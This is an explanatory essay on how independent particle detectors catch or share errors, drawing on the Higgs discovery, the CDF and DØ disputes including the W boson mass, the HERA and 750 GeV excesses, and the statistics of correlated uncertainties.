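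ATLAS used similar safeguards. In recollections published by CERN, an ATLAS physicist lists hidden signal regions and separate checks on every important background, in addition to the internal review. The team finished its analyses of decays into two photons and into four electrons or muons in time for the announcement, but not its analysis of decays into two W bosons.

The blinding was incomplete in one respect. Both teams combined the new data with the 2011 data, which they already knew contained an excess. If chance had enlarged the 2011 excess, it would also have enlarged the combined excess. The new data alone were a cleaner test, because the analysts had decided how to analyze them before seeing whether the excess reappeared.

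Each team had seen the other's December results, so both expected a peak near 125 GeV. They kept their 2012 results private, but rumours circulated on physics blogs in June. Blinding limited the damage a leak could do, because a CMS physicist who heard a rumour about ATLAS could not adjust the CMS selections to match it once the team had approved them. The remaining danger was that someone would see a peak in the expected place and stop checking for errors too soon.

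### From the seminar to the published papers

On 4 July 2012, both teams presented their results at CERN. *CMS and ATLAS bosons* (Science in the net, 2012) gives the figures as 125.3 GeV and 4.9 sigma for CMS, and 126.5 GeV and 5 sigma for ATLAS. The ATLAS excess was most significant at 126.5 GeV, which is not quite the same as the best estimate of the particle's mass.

The discovery papers, published that September, gave somewhat different numbers. By then ATLAS had added the decays into two W bosons, which raised its significance to 5.9 sigma. These decays produce neutrinos, which escape undetected, so they appear as a broad excess instead of a narrow peak and give little information about the mass.

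| | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Two photons | 4.5 sigma, strongest at 126.5 GeV | 4.1 sigma, strongest at 125 GeV |
| Four electrons or muons | 3.6 sigma, strongest at 125.0 GeV | 3.2 sigma, strongest at 125.6 GeV |
| Two W bosons | 2.8 sigma | 1.6 sigma |
| All channels together | 5.9 sigma | 5.0 sigma |
| Expected if the Higgs boson exists | 4.9 sigma | 5.8 sigma |
| Measured mass | 126.0 ± 0.6 GeV | 125.3 ± 0.6 GeV |

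The CMS total also includes decays into tau leptons and bottom quarks, which showed almost no excess at the time. The expected significance is what each team would typically see if the Higgs boson exists and behaves as theory predicts. ATLAS observed a higher significance than expected and CMS a lower one, so the observed values of 5.9 and 5.0 sigma don't show that ATLAS was the more sensitive experiment.

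After correcting for the look-elsewhere effect, ATLAS still had 5.1 sigma over its whole mass range. CMS had 4.5 sigma from 110 to 145 GeV, below the usual threshold for a discovery. But there was little reason to apply the full correction to CMS when ATLAS had found a peak in the same place.

The two masses differed by 0.7 GeV. If the errors were independent, the uncertainty in that difference was about 0.9 GeV, so the results were compatible. Each team had also seen the particle in two kinds of decay, which are measured largely by different parts of the detector, so one faulty component could hardly have produced all four peaks.

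### The mass from 2015 to 2026

In 2015 the teams combined their measurements from the LHC's first run and obtained a mass of 125.09 ± 0.24 GeV. Combining results also serves as a check, because, as Junk and Lyons explain, members of each experiment usually do the calculation with their own methods and compare the answers, and the exchange can expose mistakes in the files the teams share.

The four measurements that went into the combination didn't agree especially well:

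| | Two photons | Four electrons or muons |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 126.0 ± 0.5 GeV | 124.5 ± 0.5 GeV |
| CMS | 124.7 ± 0.3 GeV | 125.6 ± 0.5 GeV |

ATLAS measured a mass about two sigma higher from decays into photons than from decays into four leptons, while CMS found the lower mass from photons. If two particles had caused the gap in ATLAS, a heavier one decaying into photons and a lighter one into four leptons, both detectors would have found the same order, so chance or calibration errors were a better explanation. More ATLAS data would have shown whether the gap was due to chance, but not necessarily whether a calibration error or a second particle had caused it.

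By 2023, ATLAS had combined its measurements of the two kinds of decay from the LHC's first two runs and found a Higgs mass of 125.11 ± 0.11 GeV. CMS presented its own combined measurement at a conference in Belgium in October 2026. The CMS Collaboration's *How much does the Higgs boson weigh?* gives a mass of 125.065 ± 0.088 GeV, the most precise value from a single experiment so far.

The gap between the teams has therefore fallen from 0.7 GeV to 0.045 GeV, about a third of the present uncertainty in the difference. Two independent measurements will be at least this close about a quarter of the time, so the agreement isn't suspicious, even given the history of results that agree too well.

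The teams have not yet combined these latest values. A simple weighted average gives about 125.08 ± 0.07 GeV, but it treats all the errors as independent. Interference between photon pairs lowers the masses measured from photons in both experiments by nearly 0.03 GeV, which is no longer negligible next to an uncertainty of 0.07 GeV. A proper combination will have to account for this shift and for the Z boson mass that both teams use in their calibrations.

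### What the second experiment added

If the errors of ATLAS and CMS are independent, averaging their 2012 measurements reduces the uncertainty in the Higgs boson's mass almost as much as unlimited extra data from ATLAS alone would have. The ATLAS mass had a statistical uncertainty of 0.4 GeV and a systematic uncertainty of 0.4 GeV, for a total of 0.57 GeV. Twice as much data of the same kind would have reduced the statistical part to 0.28 GeV and the total to 0.49 GeV. Unlimited data would still have left the systematic 0.4 GeV. Averaging the ATLAS and CMS masses gives an uncertainty of about 0.42 GeV.

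This calculation somewhat understates what a single detector can do, because longer runs also improve its calibration. Better calibration accounts for much of the fall in the ATLAS uncertainty from 0.57 to 0.11 GeV. ATLAS had also ruled out a statistical fluke without CMS, at 5.9 sigma, and its peak in four leptons was a partial check on its peak in photons.

ATLAS could not, on its own, check for errors common to all its channels. They relied on the same electronics to select collisions, on reconstruction software written by the same collaboration, and on reviewers who had worked together for twenty years. If any of these had produced a false excess near 125 GeV, more data would have made it more significant. CMS had its own electronics, software and reviewers, and it found a peak at a compatible mass using selections it had fixed before looking at the results.

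## What errors has a second detector caught, and which disagreements remain?

ATLAS and CMS agreed about the Higgs boson. The Tevatron's two detectors, CDF and DØ, have a longer record of disagreements. They recorded collisions between protons and antiprotons until 2011. *Legacy limits and hints of New Physics at the Tevatron* (2011) calls them "remarkably similar in their design", although CDF's tracker was almost twice as wide and DØ's magnetic field was stronger. About 500 physicists worked on each detector, according to *Tevatron Collider Program* (2012).

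Most of the cases below come from the former DØ physicists Grannis and Montgomery.

| Claim | Strength of the claim | The other Tevatron detector | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDF, 2011: a peak near 144 GeV in pairs of jets | 3.2 sigma, later 4.1 | DØ saw no peak | Disappeared when CDF improved its analysis |
| CDF: "ghost muons" that start far from the collision | About 12% of the muons studied | DØ found 0.4 ± 0.6% | Consensus against the claim |
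| DØ, 2008: an Ω_b particle with a mass of 6165 MeV | Uncertainty below 20 MeV | CDF found 6054 MeV | DØ conceded |
| DØ, 2016: X(5568), a particle made of four different quarks and antiquarks | 6.7 sigma | CDF did not see it | Unsettled |
| DØ: unequal numbers of positive and negative muon pairs | 3.9 sigma from theory | CDF could not check | Unsettled |
| CDF, 2022: a W boson mass of 80,433.5 MeV | Uncertainty of 9.4 MeV | DØ had found 80,375 ± 23 MeV | Unsettled, but most averages leave CDF out |

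### Three corrected claims

In 2011 the CDF team studied collisions that seemed to produce two jets and a W boson, one of the particles that carry the weak nuclear force. The team calculated the mass a single particle would have had if it had decayed into the two jets. *Invariant Mass Distribution of Jet Pairs* (2011) reports more events between 120 and 160 GeV than known processes could explain. *What the Tevatron Found?* (Buckley, Hooper and colleagues, 2011) recounts that by July the excess had reached 4.1 sigma and attracted great interest from theorists.

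The DØ team followed almost the same procedure as CDF and saw no peak. It put the likelihood of a new particle, produced as often as the CDF data implied, below one in 100,000. At least one team had to be wrong, but Buckley and colleagues noted that there was no widely accepted explanation. ATLAS and CMS also failed to confirm the peak.

The CDF team's own later analysis removed the excess. Aaltonen, Amerio and colleagues (2014), in *Invariant-mass distribution of jet pairs produced in association with a W boson*, used more than twice as many events and studied systematic errors more closely. They corrected the energies of simulated quark jets and gluon jets separately, and improved their estimate of events that only look like a W boson with jets because of how the detector responds. With these changes, the data matched the accepted theory. Without them, more data might well have made the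 false peak more significant.

The disagreement over ghost muons was resolved less clearly. Heavy particles usually travel only millimetres before they decay, but about 12 per cent of the muons in one CDF study seemed to start more than 1.5 centimetres from the collision. The DØ measurement was compatible with zero and ruled out anything close to 12 per cent. Grannis and Montgomery write that a consensus in the field implicitly resolved the matter, but they give no cause for the CDF excess.

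The DØ and CDF masses for the Ω_b, a heavy relative of the proton, differed by about five times their combined uncertainty, far too large a gap to be due to chance. CDF later refined its value to 6047.5 ± 3.8 MeV, and LHCb, an LHC detector specialized in particles that contain bottom quarks, found 6046.2 ± 2.2 MeV. The DØ team conceded without having found a mistake. By then it had also analyzed new data of its own and found no significant signal.

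Some disagreements can be explained without an error by either team. When both teams announced the top quark in 1995, their measurements of its mass differed by nearly 25 GeV and their production rates by a factor of two. The uncertainties were large enough to account for these differences, and the results converged with later data.

### Two DØ claims that nobody has settled

Most mesons consist of one quark and one antiquark. In 2016 the DØ team announced X(5568), a particle that appeared to contain two of each, all of different types. The team saw it decay into a pion and a B_s meson, which is made of a bottom quark and a strange quark, one of them an antiquark. The signal appeared in two decays of the B_s, with a combined significance well above the conventional five-sigma threshold.

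CDF, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb all looked for the particle and did not find it. The CDF search is the most direct comparison because it used the same kind of collision at the same energy, but it conflicts with DØ's result by only about two sigma. Grannis and Montgomery suggest how all the results could be right. DØ detected muons closer to the beam line than CDF could, and there were hints in its data that the particle's decays tended to produce such muons. The LHC's collisions are denser, and physicists have seen dense collisions break up another fragile particle, X(3872). The Particle Data Group, which compiles accepted values in the field, treats the question as unresolved.

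The muon asymmetry measured at DØ is unsettled because CDF could not check it. The DØ team compared pairs of positive muons with pairs of negative ones. Such pairs can arise when a collision produces a B meson and its antiparticle, and one of them changes into the other type before both decay. A difference between the two counts could therefore reveal a difference between matter and antimatter. Checking the result required reversing a detector's magnets to cancel false differences between the counts, which only DØ could do. The DØ team could also measure each muon's momentum in two separate magnets, which let it check its background estimates.

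### The W boson mass

The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, predicts a W boson mass of about 80,357 MeV. The W mass is harder to measure than the Higgs mass because the W decays into an electron or muon and a neutrino, which escapes undetected. Physicists therefore simulate the distribution of the electron's or muon's sideways momentum for many possible W masses and find which simulation best fits the data. *Status of the W boson mass* (2025) explains that changing the mass by 10 MeV alters these distributions by only about one part in a thousand. A small error in the simulated motion of the W bosons can have a similar effect, and that motion depends on how momentum is shared among the quarks inside the proton.

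Measurements of the W boson's mass agreed reasonably well until 2022. *2012 Update of the Combination of CDF and D0 Results* (2012) gives a Tevatron average of 80,387 ± 16 MeV. In 2022 the CDF team published an analysis of its full data set, about four million W bosons, and found a mass 77 MeV above the Standard Model prediction, with about half the uncertainty of any earlier measurement.

| Experiment | W boson mass (MeV) | Particles used |
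|---|---|---|
| LEP, an earlier electron–positron collider at CERN | 80,376 ± 33 | Several kinds |
| DØ | 80,375 ± 23 | Electrons |
| CDF, 2022 | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 | Electrons and muons |
| LHCb | 80,354 ± 32 | Muons close to the beam line |
| ATLAS, after reanalysis | 80,360 ± 16 | Electrons and muons |
| CMS | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 | Muons |

DØ was the obvious detector to check CDF's measurement of the W boson mass, but its own value is only about 2.4 sigma lower. The DØ measurement uses half of the data that the detector collected in the Tevatron's second run, and *Status of the W boson mass* reports no plan to analyze the rest.

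The disagreement might have arisen because the teams used different theoretical models. In *Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements*, Amoroso, Andari and colleagues (2023) tested this by simulating each detector and calculating how its result would change under a common model, but the disagreement remained. With all the measurements included, the probability of scatter at least this large was 0.5 per cent. The group then left out each experiment in turn, and without CDF the probability rose to 91 per cent. CDF differed from the average of the others by 3.6 sigma.

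CMS had not yet measured the W mass. When it announced its result in September 2024, Fermilab, which ran the Tevatron, said in a press release that the measurement put the mystery "to rest". If the errors of CMS and CDF are independent, their results differ by about 5.4 sigma, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The CDF team has not conceded. After the CMS paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, CDF physicist Ashutosh Kotwal called any conclusions "premature" in Scientific American's *New fundamental physics measurement deepens quantum mystery*. He said CDF had measured the W boson's mass in six ways and CMS in only one of them. *Status of the W boson mass* notes that CMS's cross-checks are limited because it used only muons, and only their momentum. It also raises the question of whether CMS was justified in letting its data narrow some of the theoretical uncertainties. Kenneth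 Long, a CMS physicist, told Scientific American that he thought most physicists would now bet on the Standard Model.

Kotwal has looked for errors in CDF's own measurement. CDF's tracker was a gas-filled chamber with 30,240 wires, and a slight squeeze or bend in it could have distorted every momentum measurement. In Duke University's *Weighing in on a Puzzling Particle Heavyweight* (2025), he says he checked all possible shifts and found them too small to matter. He puts the accuracy at 25 parts per million, or about 2 MeV in the W mass, while CDF and CMS differ by about 73 MeV, or 900 parts per million. If his audit is right, misplaced wires did not cause the gap, but the audit does not rule out errors elsewhere in the analysis.

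Physicists who need a single value for the W boson's mass now usually leave out CDF's measurement. *Electroweak precision tests* (2025) excludes it partly because CMS's similarly precise measurement agrees with the older average. *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data* (Fischer, Haller and colleagues, 2026) uses a May 2026 average of 80,362.5 ± 7.7 MeV. The probability of at least as much scatter among its measurements arising by chance is 97 per cent, and adding CDF would reduce it to about 0.06 per cent. CDF is almost four sigma from the others in this comparison, rather than more than five, because using a common description of the proton widens CDF's uncertainty from 9 to 16 MeV.

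The 97 per cent is weaker support than it looks, because leaving out the most distant result will always make the rest agree better. The figure also means that the remaining measurements would agree this closely only 3 per cent of the time if their stated uncertainties were exactly right. Overly cautious uncertainties could explain this, as could the habit of checking surprising results harder than expected ones. Grannis and Montgomery leave open whether CDF made a subtle mistake or broke away from a series of measurements that had each been influenced by earlier ones.

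LHCb physicists are testing a way to make such disputes easier to investigate. *Electroweak physics and long-lived particles at LHCb* (2026) describes a measurement that corrects the muon data for detector effects before fitting a W mass. Other physicists can later repeat the fit with a better theory. The trial used two weeks of data from 2017 and does not replace LHCb's earlier result.

### Can experiments settle a dispute about experiments?

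Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied a dispute that began around 1970, when the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves with large metal bars. Other groups built similar detectors and found no waves. To decide who was right, physicists needed to know which detectors worked. But a working detector is one that gives the right result, and they needed a working detector to learn what that result was. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. In *Changing Order* (1985), he argued that experiments alone cannot break it, and that scientists reach agreement partly through negotiation within their community.

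The philosopher and former physicist Allan Franklin replied that scientists can judge a detector without assuming the disputed answer. They can feed it a known signal, see whether it reproduces familiar results, and check the analysis for specific mistakes. Weber's critics had done this, for example by sending pulses of known energy into their bars. Collins had doubted that such tests were decisive, because a detector might respond well to an artificial pulse and badly to a real gravitational wave, whose form nobody knew.

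CDF's jet excess supports Franklin. The CDF team found errors in its jet energies and background estimates, both of which physicists can test on events unrelated to the disputed peak. Expectations may still have played a part. The team knew that three other experiments had not seen the peak, and people who expect a peak to vanish may stop looking for errors once it does.

DØ's concession over the Ω_b looks closer to what Collins described, because nobody identified a fault. But the DØ team had better reasons to concede than being outnumbered. CDF and LHCb used different detectors at different colliders, and their mass measurements agree to within 1.3 MeV. Both could be wrong only through a shared cause of error or a remarkable coincidence. The consensus on ghost muons had weaker support, mainly one null result from DØ.

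The regress is hardest to escape with X(5568). Anyone who believes the particle exists can say that the other detectors were unable to detect it, and the best evidence that a detector is able to would be that it had done so. The effect of dense collisions on X(3872) gives this defence some independent support. But X(3872) is only a stand-in, as the artificial pulses were for gravitational waves, and physicists don't know whether X(5568), whose structure is unknown, would be equally fragile.

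For the W mass, both CDF and CMS have passed the kind of test that Franklin recommends. CDF calibrated its muon momenta mainly with the J/ψ, a particle of known mass. *The precision measurement of the W boson mass* (2024) reports consistent results for the upsilon, another known particle, and argues that CDF's tracker has an advantage over others because it is a single volume of gas with no gaps. CMS also calibrated with the J/ψ, and *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024) describes checks on the upsilon and the Z boson. However, *Status of the W boson mass* notes that the CMS team had to enlarge its calibration uncertainty to cover its measured Z mass. These tests check how accurately a detector measures muons, but not how accurately a simulation describes the production of W bosons.

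The physicist Matt Strassler tentatively concludes that CDF is wrong, because ATLAS and CMS agree with the other experiments and with the Standard Model, though he doesn't dismiss the possibility that ATLAS and CMS made the error. His appeal to the Standard Model comes close to Collins's circle. If physicists trust a measurement because it matches the theory, they can't also use it to test the theory. Agreement among the experiments is better evidence, but the LHC measurements depend on similar descriptions of the proton. LEP avoided that problem by colliding electrons with positrons, but the uncertainty in its result is so large that it differs from CDF's by only 1.7 sigma.

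### Competition between the teams

A second team can also change when results appear. The B_s meson turns into its antiparticle and back trillions of times a second, and physicists wanted to measure the exact rate. Experiments at earlier colliders had closed without observing this oscillation. CDF's tracker was better suited to the measurement than DØ's, so people expected CDF to make it first.

But the DØ team realized that its data gave a clear lower limit on the rate and an indication of an upper limit, and it published before CDF. The CDF team then produced a more precise value, and later improved it using essentially the same data. *The XYZ states* (2019) dates the first CDF measurement to 2006. Grannis and Montgomery think it plausible that competition from DØ pushed the CDF team to finish, but they infer this from the timing and are writing from the DØ side.

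If they are right, competition led the CDF team to publish the measurement sooner. The team may also have published before extracting all it could from the data, since the same data soon gave a better result. No error followed in this case, but a team hurrying to publish first has less time to find its mistakes.

### Errors missing from the record

Most of these accounts come from former DØ physicists, and in at least one case they make DØ's correction sound more decisive than it was. In the 1990s, CDF saw more jets than expected at the highest energies, which might have meant that quarks have smaller parts. Grannis and Montgomery write that DØ contradicted this with more data. *Inclusive Jet and Dijet Production at the Tevatron* reports the DØ team's own comparison of the two data sets. The probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed was 5.4 per cent with statistical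 errors alone, but 96 per cent once the team included both experiments' systematic errors, so the measurements were compatible.

CDF physicists might also have sorted the cases differently. Four experiments failed to find X(5568), more than the number that failed to find the jet peak, yet Grannis and Montgomery class the particle as unresolved. They do include DØ's mistake over the Ω_b, so their list isn't limited to their rival's failures.

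Even a neutral list would reveal little about how often a second detector catches an error. Physicists notice a mistake when two results conflict. If CDF and DØ made the same mistake, or both saw the same false excess, their results would agree and nobody would have a reason to add the case to the list. Errors are just as easy to miss in measurements that only one detector could make. Physicists therefore know at least roughly how many errors were caught, but not how many there were in total, so they cannot calculate the fraction that a second detector catches.

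## How much is agreement worth when two experiments can share an error?

Two detectors have sometimes agreed on a result that later turned out to be false. Both may have recorded chance excesses in the same place, or their errors may have had the same cause. Later data often help to show which explanation is right.

### Too many violent collisions at HERA

HERA collided protons with positrons, the antiparticles of electrons. Its two detectors, H1 and ZEUS, measured how hard each positron struck a quark inside the proton. Physicists express this as Q², roughly the square of the momentum transferred between them, in GeV².

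In data from 1994 to 1996, the H1 team found 12 collisions with Q² above 15,000, where theory predicted about 4.7. Adloff, Aid and colleagues, in *Observation of Events at Very High Q^2 in ep Collisions at HERA*, put the chance of finding at least that many at 0.6 per cent. The ZEUS team found two collisions above 35,000, where theory predicted 0.145. Breitweg, Derrick and colleagues (1997), in *Comparison of ZEUS Data with Standard Model Predictions*, found an equally unlikely excess above some value of Q² in about 6 per cent of simulated experiments.

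For Q² above 15,000, the two detectors together recorded 24 collisions, against 13.4 predicted by theory. Bassler and Bernardi, in *Some Properties of the Very High Q^2 Events of HERA*, put the probability of this at 0.74 per cent. But most of the excess came from H1. ZEUS recorded 12 collisions against about 8.7 predicted, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in six.

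The details agreed less well than the totals. If leptoquarks had caused the excess, both detectors should have found events at the same mass. Seven of H1's events clustered near 200 GeV, where theory predicted about one. *Rencontres de Moriond '98* gives the chance of this as 0.026 per cent at that particular mass, and under 1 per cent for an equally unlikely cluster anywhere between 80 and 250 GeV. The five heaviest ZEUS events were spread from 191 to 253 GeV. Bassler and Bernardi recalculated the masses with a method that corrects for photons the positron emits before the collision. This reduced the gap between the two experiments' average masses from 26 ± 10 to 17 ± 7 GeV, still too large for a single narrow particle to be likely.

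New data soon weakened the case. *HERA Data and Leptoquarks in Supersymmetry* (1997) reports that by August 1997 H1 had six more events where theory predicted about three, and ZEUS had six where theory predicted six. *A Search for Leptoquark Bosons and Lepton Flavor Violation in Positron-Proton Collisions* reports that the cluster near 200 GeV did not appear in H1's 1997 data alone. *Search for First Generation Leptoquarks in ep Collisions at HERA* (2011) found that the complete H1 data, about 31 times the size of the original sample, agreed with the accepted theory.

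Both teams relied on the same kind of prediction, which depends on how quarks share the proton's momentum. A small error there may have contributed to both excesses, but chance is a much better explanation for most of the excess. Breitweg and colleagues put the uncertainty in the predicted rate at about 6.5 per cent, whereas H1 saw two and a half times the predicted number. They also considered the proton's gluons, because theorists had explained CDF's surplus of high-energy jets by assuming more gluons, but the same change had little effect on the HERA prediction. A wrong prediction would also have kept producing an excess in later data.

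### The 750 GeV excess

In December 2015, the ATLAS and CMS teams at the LHC both reported more photon pairs with a mass near 750 GeV than expected. No known particle has that mass. The ATLAS figures below come from *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016), and the CMS figures come from *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015).

| | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
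| Local significance, 2015 data | 3.9 sigma | 2.8–2.9 sigma |
| Global significance, 2015 data | 2.1 sigma | Below 1 sigma |
| With 2012 data added | Not combined | 3.4 sigma local, 1.6 global |
| Width of the peak that fitted best | About 45 GeV | Much narrower |
| 2016 data | No significant excess | No noticeable excess |

The CMS team called its excess "modest" and said it needed more data. But the theory paper *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) estimated that the two excesses together exceeded three sigma even after correction for the look-elsewhere effect, and called this "strong evidence for new physics".

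A rough calculation gives a similar number. The global p-value for ATLAS was about one in 56. If a CMS excess in any of three neighbouring places would have counted as a match, as in the estimate for the 2011 Higgs hints, the chance of a 2.9 sigma match was about one in 180. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, gives about one in 1,000 for the pair, or 3.1 sigma.

That is unlikely for one pair of searches, but the teams carry out many. If they ran 300 pairs, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a coincidence this strong, the chance of at least one would be about 26 per cent. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) warns that correcting for the number of searches is hard or impossible to do thoroughly, because nobody has an agreed list of all the searches that could have caused excitement.

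*Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (2016) reports a 3.4-sigma excess at 730 GeV in a reanalysis of the 2015 data. ATLAS collected nearly four times as much data in 2016. The significance of a real signal grows with the square root of the amount of data, so a particle produced at the rate the 2015 data implied should have given an excess of about 6.6 sigma in the 2016 data. A constant error in the predicted background should have given a similar excess. The team found no significant excess in the 2016 data.

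A shared fault would therefore have had to affect both detectors in 2015 and disappear by 2016. CMS did have a temporary fault in its magnet's cooling system, and *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016) reports that CMS recorded some of its data with the magnet off. But that fault could not have created a peak in ATLAS. Two chance excesses explain the episode better than a shared fault does.

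### Higgs decays into a Z boson and a photon

The accepted theory predicts that a Higgs boson will occasionally decay into a Z boson and a photon, so here the teams were measuring how often it does. In data from 2015 to 2018, ATLAS found a 2.2-sigma excess and CMS a 2.7-sigma excess. Their combined result reached 3.4 sigma, enough to count as evidence, and gave a rate 2.2 ± 0.7 times the predicted one. At the predicted rate, the combination would typically have reached only 1.6 sigma.

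ATLAS later added data from 2022 to 2024, which more than doubled its sample. It then measured a rate about 1.3 times the prediction, with a significance of 2.5 sigma. That is lower than the earlier 3.4 sigma partly because it leaves out CMS. The significance from ATLAS alone rose from 2.2 to 2.5 sigma. The change in rate is more informative, because the ATLAS average could only have fallen from about 2.0 to 1.3 times the prediction if the new data gave roughly the predicted rate.

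Chance probably enlarged both of the earlier excesses. Grannis and Montgomery remark that first observations generally benefit from upward fluctuations, since a result is more likely to cross a threshold when chance has raised it. The excesses could also have shared a cause, because both teams divided their counts by the same theoretical prediction. If that prediction had been too low, though, the new ATLAS data should also have come out high. The uncertainties are still too large to rule out a low prediction, so the case for chance is weaker than at 750 GeV.

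### Ten experiments and one false particle

Chance cannot so easily explain the reports of the Θ⁺, the particle that one experiment failed to find again when it repeated its measurement with more data. Junk and Lyons count four experiments that reported it in 2003, with significances of four to five sigma, and six more in the next couple of years. Other experiments, many with far more events, did not find it, and physicists concluded that the particle does not exist.

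Junk and Lyons suggest several causes. Some teams estimated their backgrounds poorly or used weak methods to calculate significance. Others chose their events without blinding, when everyone knew where the peak was supposed to be. Unlucky fluctuations may also have contributed. The detectors and reactions differed, but many of the analysts shared an expectation and had similar habits, so the ten reports were worth much less than ten independent ones.

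### The arithmetic of correlated errors

Statisticians describe how strongly two errors are related with a correlation, r. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. Suppose that n measurements have the same typical error s, and that every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of their average, which is the square of its typical error, is

variance = s² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

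If r is 0, this becomes s²/n, and the error shrinks with every measurement. If r is 1, it is s² however many measurements there are. The effective number is how many fully independent measurements would give an equally precise average:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

| Correlation r | Effective number for two | Error of the average of two | Typical gap between the two | Effective number for ten |
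|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.71 s | 1.41 s | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 0.77 s | 1.26 s | 3.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.87 s | 1.00 s | 1.82 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 0.95 s | 0.63 s | 1.22 |

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r. With a correlation of 0.2, even a thousand detectors are worth no more than five independent ones.

The fourth column shows why close agreement can mislead. Correlated measurements tend to lie closer together than independent ones because their shared error moves both by the same amount. At a correlation of 0.8, the gap is typically less than half what it would be with independent errors, although the average of the two measurements is less accurate. A reader who sees only the two results might take the small gap as a sign of accuracy.

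The correlation depends on how much of each error is shared. If each measurement has an error of its own with typical size u and a common error with typical size c, then s² = u² + c² and

r = c² / (u² + c²).

The total uncertainties in the two-photon Higgs masses are 0.14 GeV for ATLAS and 0.15 GeV for CMS. Both teams include about 0.026 GeV for interference, which they estimated with the same program. If this known error were the only one they shared, the correlation would be about 0.03, and the two measurements would be worth 1.94 independent ones.

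### When both answers are wrong together

Many scientific questions, such as whether a particle exists, have a yes-or-no answer. Suppose each of two sources gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a mistaken assumption, makes both wrong 5 per cent of the time. It accounts for half of each source's errors. In the other 95 per cent of cases, each source has to be wrong about 5.3 per cent of the time to bring its total to 10 per cent. The chance that both are wrong is then

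0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053,

or about 5.3 per cent. Each source is exactly as reliable as before, but they are wrong together five times as often.

A scientist usually wants to know how far to trust an answer on which both sources agree. Each source alone is wrong 10 per cent of the time. An answer they agree on is wrong 1.2 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, and 5.8 per cent of the time with the shared cause.

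Adding more sources with the same weakness doesn't help. If ten of them agree, the answer is wrong about 8.3 per cent of the time, which is worse than when two agree. The ten always agree when the shared cause operates, but when it doesn't, at least one will often make a mistake of its own and break the agreement. Unanimity is therefore partly evidence that the shared cause is operating.

Measuring a number instead of answering yes or no gives physicists some protection against false agreement, because two independent errors seldom produce the same wrong value. The HERA detectors both found more events than expected, but at different masses, which was an early reason for doubt. A shared error gives no such warning, because it can easily shift both results to the same value.

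### How a combination treats shared uncertainties

When ATLAS and CMS combine their results, they must decide which uncertainties are common to both. They represent each possible error with an adjustable number called a nuisance parameter. An error specific to one detector gets a parameter that affects only that detector's data, while a common error gets a single parameter that affects both detectors' data.

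In the simplest case, two teams measure a mass m and obtain x₁ and x₂. Each has its own error of typical size u, and a common error δ, of typical size c, moves both results. The physicists look for the values of m and δ that make this sum as small as possible:

(x₁ − m − δ)²/u² + (x₂ − m − δ)²/u² + δ²/c².

The first two terms measure how badly the values fit the data. The last one penalizes large values of δ, based on what physicists know about the shared error from other sources. Because δ moves both results equally, comparing x₁ with x₂ gives no information about it. The best estimate of m is the plain average of x₁ and x₂, with a variance of u²/2 + c². Adding the second team's result halves the contribution from u² but leaves c² unchanged.

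Suppose u and c are both 0.10 GeV. Each team's total uncertainty is then 0.14 GeV. If the physicists treated the errors as independent, they would calculate an uncertainty of 0.10 GeV for the average. The correct figure is 0.12 GeV.

Real combinations work the same way with many more parameters. The 2015 combination of Higgs mass measurements had about 300, many of them describing the shape of the background in photon pairs. Junk and Lyons say that combining the underlying data is generally better than combining the published results, though more complicated. They add that much of the teams' discussion is about how to identify the systematic uncertainties and how large they are.

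*Measurement and QCD Analysis of Neutral and Charged Current Cross Sections* shows these choices more clearly in a smaller case. The H1 team fitted eight of its own data sets together. It used one parameter for the subtraction of electronic noise, because any mistake there would affect all eight sets. It used two for the energy of the scattered electron or positron, one for the sets at lower Q² and another for the rest. In total, it used 18 parameters for eight sources of error. The team also allowed for a 0.5 per cent uncertainty common to all its luminosity measurements, because they all relied on the same theoretical calculation.

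The same paper contains an example of how a shared error limits the benefit of combining data. The team measured how often a collision turns the positron into a neutrino. Its 1999–2000 data gave 19.19 picobarns, a unit physicists use for such rates, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.61 and a systematic uncertainty of 0.82. Adding the data from 1994 to 1997 reduced the statistical uncertainty to 0.52, but the systematic uncertainty fell only to 0.81 because the team treated the systematic errors in the two periods as fully correlated.

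Teams sometimes overstate an uncertainty to be safe, but this can also make their combined result look too precise, even when every team does it. Junk and Lyons explain that the fit may then treat a measurement as more sensitive to a nuisance parameter than it really is, and use that measurement to constrain the parameter too tightly.

The larger limitation is that physicists can assign a parameter only to an error they have thought of. If they overlook a shared error, they effectively set its size c to zero. In the Θ⁺ searches, no parameter for noise or calibration would have accounted for the effect of knowing where to look.

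### Would agreement otherwise be a coincidence?

Philosophers call a result robust if several different methods lead to it. Ian Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983) gives a well-known argument for trusting such results. Biologists had seen small dense bodies in blood platelets with an electron microscope and wondered whether the instrument had created them. They placed the cells on a grid with labelled squares and looked at the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, which uses entirely different physics. The bodies appeared in the same positions. Hacking argued that this would be an absurd coincidence if the bodies were not real.

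The 750 GeV excess was a coincidence of this sort, though much less absurd. Hacking's biologists matched many bodies, one after another, in positions they could check, whereas ATLAS and CMS matched one modest peak that could have appeared in a great many places, and they disagreed about its width. The argument depends on how detailed the match is and how many chances there were for it to arise.

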